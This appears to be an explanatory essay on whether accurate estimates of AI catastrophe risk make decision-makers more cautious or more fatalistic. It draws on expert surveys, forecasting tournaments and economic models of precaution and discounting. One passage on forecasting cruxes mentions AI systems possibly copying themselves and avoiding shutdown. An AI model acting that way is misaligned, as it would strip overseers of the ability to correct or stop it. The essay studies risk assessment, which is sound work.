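# Do calibrated estimates of AI catastrophe risk produce caution or fatalism?

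## What a calibrated estimate is and how it can change a decision

Many researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies put a number on the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently disempowers it. A person's overall number is informally called their p(doom). These numbers vary widely, and a good deal of work goes into improving them. Much of that work assumes that the people who build and govern AI would act with more caution if they had accurate estimates. Caution here means action, such as delay, testing, restriction or an agreement with rivals, that lowers the risk but requires some sacrifice from whoever takes it.

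Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, states this assumption unusually plainly. It argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to seize control, but many underestimate the chance that they will, so most of the danger comes from "unforced errors". If people were going to hold well-calibrated beliefs about an AI takeover, the essay's estimate of the probability of one would "more than halve". *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding the situation or missing a cheaper solution, and few from malice. But it also concedes that people sometimes know about a problem and still do too little, or fail to coordinate. If that happens often, better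 estimates will reduce the risk less than the Forethought essay suggests.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. The table shows two invented forecasters, each with 150 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened (calibrated forecaster) | Events that happened (overconfident forecaster) |
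|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 36 |

The second forecaster's "10%" events happened 24% of the time, and the "90%" events only 72% of the time.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose someone gives 10% to each of ten events, and one of them happens. The nine events that didn't happen contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each, the one that did contributes 0.9² = 0.81, and the score is (0.09 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. If the same person had said 40% every time, the score would have been twice as high, at (9 × 0.16 + 0.36) / 10 = 0.18.

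The score rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration. Someone who gives 10% to every event in a class where a tenth happen is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell which ones are coming. The score also barely penalizes small errors about rare events, even when they are large in proportion. If the true frequency is 2% and the forecaster says 1%, the error adds only (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 to the expected penalty, although a decision about a catastrophe might depend on that factor of two. And an AI catastrophe has no past cases to score, so it is hard to know whose estimate to trust.

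Becoming better calibrated can make a person more worried or less worried. One person might do it by correcting an estimate from 2% to 10%, and another by correcting one from 40% to 5%. The hope that accuracy will bring caution therefore depends on the assumption that the people whose decisions matter mostly underestimate the risk.

When people overestimate a risk, giving them an accurate figure can have the opposite effect. *Socially Optimal Mistakes?* (Abel, Byker and Carpenter, 2020) surveyed 928 Americans online in March 2020, asking how likely people of various ages were to die if infected with the coronavirus. On average, participants overestimated the risk for everyone up to the age of 70, and for the young by about a factor of ten. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the best available figure for their own age, and recorded, without participants' knowledge, how long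 each person watched informational videos. Learning the figure reduced the share who watched a video on protecting old people by 9 percentage points, or 28%, so overestimating the risk had apparently made people more willing to learn how to protect others. The results were noisier than the researchers had expected, which makes the exact size of the effect unreliable.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

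Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is p₀ without some precaution and p₁ with it, that the catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that the precaution costs C. A decision-maker who goes by expected losses should pay for the precaution if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

For a given loss and cost, whether a precaution is worth buying depends on how much it reduces the probability of the loss, not on how high that probability was to begin with. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and the precaution costs 20. If it lowers the risk from 10% to 7%, the expected saving is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units, so it is worth buying. If it lowers the risk from 40% to 39%, the expected saving is only 10 units, so it isn't worth buying, even though the initial risk is four times as high. If it eliminates a 3% risk, the expected saving is again 30 units, and it is worth buying.

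This sounds odd because many everyday precautions remove nearly all of the risk they address. An umbrella brings the chance of getting soaked close to zero. When p₁ = 0, the rule is to take the precaution if p₀ is greater than C/L, which with the numbers above means any risk over 2%. Only the level of risk matters then, and a higher estimate can only favour action. A higher estimate also favours action if the precaution removes a fixed share of the risk, say 30%, because the expected loss it prevents grows in proportion to the estimate. But whether the share stays fixed as the estimate rises is an empirical question.

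Charles Jones (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. This is the L in the calculation, and it is large even though Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. How much to spend then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year of the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

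So in this model a higher estimate does justify more spending, because Jones assumes that money removes a given share of whatever risk there is. But his approximate formula also shows how the result can collapse. The best share of GDP to spend is roughly

(what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk) − 1/(ξT),

where T is the number of years and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline the first term is 0.6 of a year's GDP and the second is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. (The difference, 40% of GDP, is too large for the approximation to be accurate, which is why the exact answer is so much lower.) Now suppose that a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk. The second term becomes 1/(0.1 × 10) = 1, the difference is negative, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The estimate of the risk is still 1%. Jones finds the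 same pattern in his wider set of scenarios: the cases for spending nothing essentially combine a low risk with a poor technology for reducing it.

### From estimate to action

The rule applies to someone who already has an estimate and trusts it. In practice, an estimate makes a person more careful only if they believe it, the loss would fall on them or on people they care about, an effective action exists, and rivals don't cancel that action's effect. Any of these conditions can fail, and what people do next depends on which one does.

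People who don't believe an estimate will dismiss it, sometimes for principled reasons. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that all published probabilities of AI extinction are beliefs of this kind. The essay allows that forecasts may still help companies and other private decision-makers. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why forecasting has stayed niche, lists some less principled reasons: powerful people find it threatening to have someone track their record, a forecaster's good average means little to a person facing a single high-stakes choice, and forecasters usually answer "will Y happen?" when the person in charge wants to know "should we do X?"

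People may also only partly believe an estimate. In a follow-up experiment, Abel and colleagues found that participants called the true coronavirus figures relevant and credible but still overestimated the risk, though by less. Many had described the risk as "low" while greatly overestimating it, and said afterwards that the true figure wasn't much different from their own, when it was often ten times smaller. A company director whose estimate of AI catastrophe risk rose from 1% to 10% could well call both numbers "unlikely" too.

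When people believe the estimate but the loss falls mostly on others, they respond with indifference. This can happen even though an AI catastrophe would presumably reach the people who caused it, because the L in the rule is only the loss to whoever decides. For a founder who values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure, a 1% risk of death costs $10 million in expectation. If a delay would cost them $50 million, a purely selfish founder goes ahead. At the official figure, the same risk costs the roughly 340 million people of the United States $100,000 each, or about $34 trillion in total. More accurate probabilities don't close that gap, though information about who bears the loss may help with people who are not purely selfish. When Abel and colleagues told participants the risk to the elderly as well as their own, the drop in viewing of the video about old people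 disappeared, and participants became almost 7 percentage points more likely to donate to the public health agency's emergency fund.

The third link concerns efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one can take it. Without efficacy, a high estimate can lead to fatalism, which here means believing that the outcome will be the same whatever one does, and therefore not acting. Psychologists often use the word a little more loosely. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines it as the belief that one's actions have little or no significant effect on important outcomes, and treats it partly as a personality trait and partly as a product of circumstances, such as an invisible virus that people catch without knowing where.

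If no available action would lower the risk, then p₀ − p₁ is zero, spending nothing is the right choice under the rule, and resignation is not a mistake. But a high p₀ does not imply that the reduction must be zero. An action might still bring a 60% risk down to 30%, and a person who hears "60%" and gives up would forgo that large reduction. There is some evidence that beliefs about efficacy can be influenced. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes an experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which readers became more fatalistic after a message that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts against it might do more harm than good, and less fatalistic after a message about how well coping efforts worked.

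A company's rivals can remove its reason to delay. Suppose delaying would cut the risk from 10% to 7% if its competitors also delayed, but only to 9.8% if they carried on. With the earlier numbers, the benefit of delay falls from 30 to 2, while the company gives up more than the original 20 because it also loses its lead. It may believe the estimate, dread the loss and know how to be careful, and still join a race, a contest that rewards being first and in which care slows a company down. *What's important in AI for epistemics* accepts in a footnote that races are a separate reason to worry about takeover, especially where the participants see losing to a rival as comparably bad to losing control to AI. It predicts that a state that saw a significant risk would stop races at home, and is "decently optimistic" that an international race would stop too if everyone involved put the risk at 20%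 or more. This is a guess, and it depends heavily on every participant sharing that view of the risk. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats coordination as a separate problem, since local incentives can keep groups from an outcome that all of them would prefer. It therefore proposes tools for negotiation and treaty verification as well as forecasting.

All four of these responses can follow an estimate that has gone up. When an estimate goes down, people may respond with risk compensation, which means taking more risk because they feel safer and so offsetting some or all of a safety gain. Someone who learns that a danger is an eighth of what they had feared should probably drop a few precautions. But relaxing becomes a problem when a new safeguard lowers the estimate and people offset the gain by going faster, or when the extra risk falls on someone else. The pandemic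 experiment looks more like the second case. Participants who learned that their own risk was lower than they had thought spent as much time as before on a video about protecting themselves, and older people lost out.

### Who decides

The decision-makers on AI are mainly developers, governments, voters and researchers, and each group tends to have different reasons for not acting on a risk estimate. A developer can delay a system but has competitors and a large private stake in going ahead. A government can restrict its own companies but not foreign ones, and has to justify the restrictions to people who don't share its estimate. A voter would bear the full loss from a catastrophe but has almost no influence alone, so is likely to doubt that acting would help. Researchers can change what they work on or quit, but may suspect that someone else would take the job.

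Most experiments on how people respond to risk use students or members of the public, so the results may not carry over to people in power. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, and in 2022 reported that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, pointed out that most of the treatments had no effect on either group, which would make the two groups appear to respond alike. Of the 139 effects they considered genuine tests, only 28 were significant among the public, and elites responded differently in 43% of those 28.

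Guntermann and Lenz think 28 cases are too few for a strong conclusion, and selecting cases because one group showed a significant effect will tend to exaggerate the gap between the groups. They also found that elites and citizens gave similar answers without any treatment, with a correlation of 0.87. So the evidence doesn't show that leaders are fundamentally different from the public, but it does mean that a warning that frightens or calms a sample of the public may affect a minister quite differently. The elites in these studies were people such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and we don't know how far the findings apply to the head of an AI company.

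## Estimates of AI catastrophe and how far they can be trusted

Individual estimates of the risk span almost the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Researchers have tried to get better estimates by asking many people the same precise question, sometimes with months to think and money at stake.

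### The main surveys and panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome about this bad.

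The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved fewer people over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Participants wrote out their reasons and debated them in teams. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

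The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. The institute asked participants about two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

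| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
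| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

Estimates depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. Superforecasters thought AI was more than five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. Only the researcher survey includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

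A lower threshold for "catastrophe" can produce much more alarming numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody did anything new about them. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The separate 2026 expert panel gave no more than a one-in-four chance that an AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The outcomes don't match exactly, but the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile unless the 18 risks overlap a great deal.

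Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question as the AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Critics have suspected a milder version of this problem in the researcher survey, since only 15% of those invited took part and worried people might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also raises the possibility that 5% is simply what people write when they mean "unlikely but possible".

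### Do the answers fit together?

We can check whether such estimates are consistent without waiting for 2100, and the researchers' answers often aren't. When asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction a mean of 9%. When asked only about extinction or disempowerment, they gave 16.2%. The first question covers a wider range of disasters and assumes that human-level AI arrives, so its figure should, if anything, be higher. Another group estimated the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI causing those outcomes in any way, even though loss of control is only one of the ways.

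Estimates of small risks are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the tournament project in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were far lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less with wording, but nobody has shown how much less.

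The researchers' 5%, the tournament experts' 3% and the 2026 panel's 2–10% look fairly close, although they refer to different outcomes. This agreement would be more reassuring if the different methods produced independent estimates, but many of the participants read the same arguments and have seen one another's published estimates.

### How the forecasters have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 shorter-range questions have resolved and that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Their worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks for language models, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average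 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

There is little evidence that superforecasters are also too optimistic about extinction. Four questions that all depended on the same burst of progress are closer to one test than to four, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

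People who worry about AI can forecast well in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI. The group's median forecast for benchmarks of AI research ability in 2025 was mostly right. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They suggest that people may look for confirmation of what they already think when no result could soon prove them wrong. But someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

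### Why the two sides don't converge

Four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

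The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even this movement came only partly from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to focus on AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

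Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

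Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has been fatal to others. Evidence available before 2030 seems unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

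### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these estimates. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a doubter, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. A car insurer can look at accidents among comparable drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. Extinction from AI has no comparable set of past events. We can learn very little from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

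Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good enough record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no feasible record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about 1% of events, and on those their Brier scores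 differ by something like 0.01². The average gap is therefore around 0.01³, or one in a million. If they forecast different events, luck hides a gap that small until each has made about a trillion forecasts. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than a person is likely to make.

They also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

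If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, though, it also undermines some of their own confidence. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, people who can't estimate the risk can't be sure of that either. Their answer in the essay is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, and it can do serious harm if proof arrives only with the catastrophe.

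Decision-makers who refuse to estimate a risk still act on an implicit estimate. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 20 units and the possible loss is 1,000. A government that goes by expected losses and rejects the precaution is acting as though the precaution would reduce the risk by less than 2 percentage points. AI Impacts makes the same point about policy in general, which it calls "big bets on guesses about the future". It concedes that its own survey gives only rough estimates.

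There is some evidence that probabilities are better expressed in numbers than in words. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numerical probabilities with verbal phrases makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lose the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But researchers could score those forecasts against outcomes, and a precise number can still mislead its audience. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

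### Calibration for a one-off event

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single estimate of AI catastrophe can't be calibrated or miscalibrated on its own. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome won't prove that 5% was a better or worse estimate than 50%.

People can improve the way they arrive at their estimates. They can test themselves on the most similar questions that will resolve, such as those about smaller AI disasters, and check that they give the same answer when a question is reworded. They can also check that today's estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after learning something new, weighted by how likely each is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%.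 The average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Someone who would fall to 6.2% if the event happened but stay at 25% if it didn't has made a mistake, because the weighted average is then about 21%, which should already be their estimate.

These checks can expose careless estimates, but someone who estimates 1% can pass them as easily as someone who estimates 25%. For now, careful people can defend anything from well below 1% to above 20%, and their figures also depend on what they expect others to do about the risk. The width of this range may matter less for some decisions than it seems. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

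## Theory for a single decision-maker: when a higher risk weakens the case for action

Economists have built fuller versions of the precaution rule for AI, and some of them recommend extreme caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity, with no rival who could build the technology if the planner declined. The planner can keep today's kind of economy, with consumption growing by 1.75% a year, or let AI take over production and decision-making, which might raise growth to 30% a year or kill everyone at once. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, the planner should go ahead only if the chance of extinction is below about 0.28%.

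Every median in the previous section's table exceeds this limit, including the superforecasters' 0.38%. A planner with these preferences could therefore refuse without knowing which group of forecasters to trust.

### Why the limit is so low

The limit depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure the well-being that people get from consumption C as

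u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ is the degree of risk aversion and C = 1 is the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, which counts as zero. In the baseline θ is 1.5, and well-being can then never exceed 2, however rich people become. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the zero level, which would be a dollar a year for someone who now spends $47,000. That puts their well-being at 1.99 already. Unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent, so it makes sense to risk very little for it. If people consumed only 50 times the zero level, they would have more to gain, and the same formula would give a limit of about 9%.

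Changing θ has an even larger effect. At θ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, which has no ceiling, and the limit rises to 45%. At θ = 2 it falls to about 0.001%. Jones (2025) presents a similar pattern for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. People with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% risk of extinction, while more risk-averse people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept about 25%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions do. The 0.28% limit doesn't include any such medical benefit.

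Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. In the baseline, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. The share is at least 10% under every combination of growth and discounting they tried. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. These payments assume θ = 1, whereas the 0.28% limit assumes a different θ. A planner with θ = 1 would pay heavily to remove a 10% risk but would also accept that risk if the only alternative were to do without AI.

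Because the payments buy complete safety, a higher risk estimate can only strengthen the case for them, as with the umbrella. When a safety effort leaves some risk, as most real ones do, a higher estimate can weaken the case for it in at least three ways.

### Impatience

The same two economists reach a gloomier conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), where they argue that people who recognise a high risk of extinction will have less incentive to prevent it. Suppose humanity has a chance M of dying out each year. The chance that it survives for t years is (1 − M)^t, so a benefit B that would arrive in year t is worth only (1 − M)^t × B in expectation. A selfish person also faces a yearly chance m of dying alone, and therefore values the benefit at

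(1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t × B.

For small risks, this amounts to discounting the future at a rate of M + m a year. The two risks are interchangeable to a selfish person, who dies in either case. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves also counts births, which multiply the value by (1 + b) each year, where b is the birth rate. In a population of constant size, births offset individual deaths, so b and m cancel. Only M remains, because extinction would kill the descendants too.

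A higher M greatly reduces the value of distant benefits. A benefit due in 50 years keeps 95% of its value if M is 0.1%, 36% if M is 2%, and only 0.5% if M is 10%. Someone who believes M is 10% has little reason to start a research programme that will take 50 years to produce benefits.

But Growiec and Prettner's model doesn't include a safety project. They derive the effect of extinction risk on patience and infer the effect on safety spending from that. They also allow that people might still approve an intervention if they believed it would lower the extinction risk, and this exception covers almost any safety measure worth proposing. The rest of the argument is mostly about delay. If M is 10%, a measure that takes 50 years to work will almost certainly come too late, while one that works next year loses only a tenth of its value.

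Impatience can also make people less willing to gamble on AI, since its potential riches lie in the future. In Growiec and Prettner's other model, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 69% to 45% if utility is logarithmic. With higher risk aversion (θ = 1.5), the same change slightly raises the acceptable risk, from 0.22% to 0.28%, so the effect of impatience depends on risk aversion too.

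A high risk of death can even make people more willing to pay for safety, because money is less useful to someone who will probably be dead. Economists call this the "dead-anyway effect". The simplest case in Breyer and Felder's *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005) is a person with no insurance and no wish to leave money to anyone. The amount this person would pay for a small improvement in their chance of survival is inversely proportional to that chance, so they would pay 1.8 times as much if the chance were 50% as they would if it were 90%. Breyer and Felder show that the effect can reverse for people who want to provide for their heirs, but extinction leaves no heirs, so the reversal presumably doesn't apply to it.

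Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, a large risk of death that a person can't reduce can substantially lower what they would pay to reduce another risk, while a small one hardly matters. Someone who expects a nuclear war to kill them anyway has less reason to pay for AI safety. Jones's spending model can also include such risks, by discounting the future more heavily.

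### Short futures

If humanity faces the same chance M of extinction every year, the expected number of years it has left is

1 + (1 − M) + (1 − M)² + … = 1/M.

Permanently cutting M from 2% to 1% therefore raises the expected future from 50 years to 100, while cutting it from 10% to 9% raises it from 10 years to about 11. The second cut is the same size but adds far less time, because people who escape the danger in one year still face a 9% risk the next.

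The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this in *High risk, low reward* to dispute the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He argues that people who think the risk is very high should be especially doubtful of that claim. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

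The value of a reduction in risk depends on its form. Removing a share f of this century's risk is worth f × v, whatever the risk is, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. A reform that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century to come is worth about 0.56v at 20% and 5.6v at 2%. Action is also worth less at the higher risk if later centuries are better. If value grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at 20% and 5v at 2%, because the safer world is more likely to reach the better centuries.

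The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the case for action if the dangerous period is short. He compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend a lot on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

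Suppose the risk is 20% per century for N centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Under his formula, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20v if N is 1, 16v if N is 2, 2.8v if N is 10, and 0.1v if N is 50. When N is 1, the value of removing a percentage point of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk was to begin with. Cutting it from 20% to 18% is worth 20v, and so is cutting it from 2% to zero.

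Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He considers three reasons why it might: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and settlements on other planets may survive a disaster on Earth. He finds the likely gains in wisdom far too small. He answers the economic argument by saying that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries will tend to leave safety spending to one another. Space settlements would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could presumably reach Mars.

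These doubts are reasonable, but he explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by giving control to a single system that can manage the other risks. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this if AI goes well, so his paper doesn't settle the question for them. He also says his argument does little to weaken the case for precautions that are worth their cost for people alive today. In Jones's spending model, which counts only those people and a one-time risk, the best level of spending keeps rising with the risk, to 23.2% of GDP when the risk is 2%.

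### Saturation

A higher estimate can also weaken the case for an effort because the effort reduces the risk by less at that level. One way to describe this uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% risk has odds of 1, and a 99% risk has odds of 99. Some pessimistic AI safety researchers use the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, to measure what they call "dignity". Lowering the log-odds by 1 divides the odds by about 2.72.

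The table applies the same shift to five starting risks. The last column uses the earlier example of a 1,000-unit loss and a precaution that costs 20.

| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 | 61 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 231 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 | 132 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 | 17 |

The precaution is worth taking when the estimated risk is 10%, 50% or 90%, but not when it is 1% or 99%. It reduces the risk most when the risk starts at about 62%, so a higher estimate strengthens the case for the precaution up to that level and weakens it beyond that.

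Nobody has shown that safety work shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. That assumption is plausible if a person's risk estimate is high because many things have to go right. Suppose survival depends on solving ten independent problems, each with a 63% chance of being solved. The chance of solving them all is then about 1%, and guaranteeing a solution to one raises it only to 1.6%. But someone else might put the risk at 99% because a single problem looks nearly impossible. Solving that problem would remove almost all the risk, so the two people should respond very differently to the same estimate.

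### Which assumptions decide the direction

None of the three arguments works if all the danger falls in a single period, safety follows, and the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points. Impatience then gives no reason to neglect prevention, because survivors face little further risk and have no need to discount what comes after the danger. Their future also isn't short. The effort can't saturate, because its effect is the same at every level of risk. The original precaution rule therefore still applies, and only the size of the risk reduction counts.

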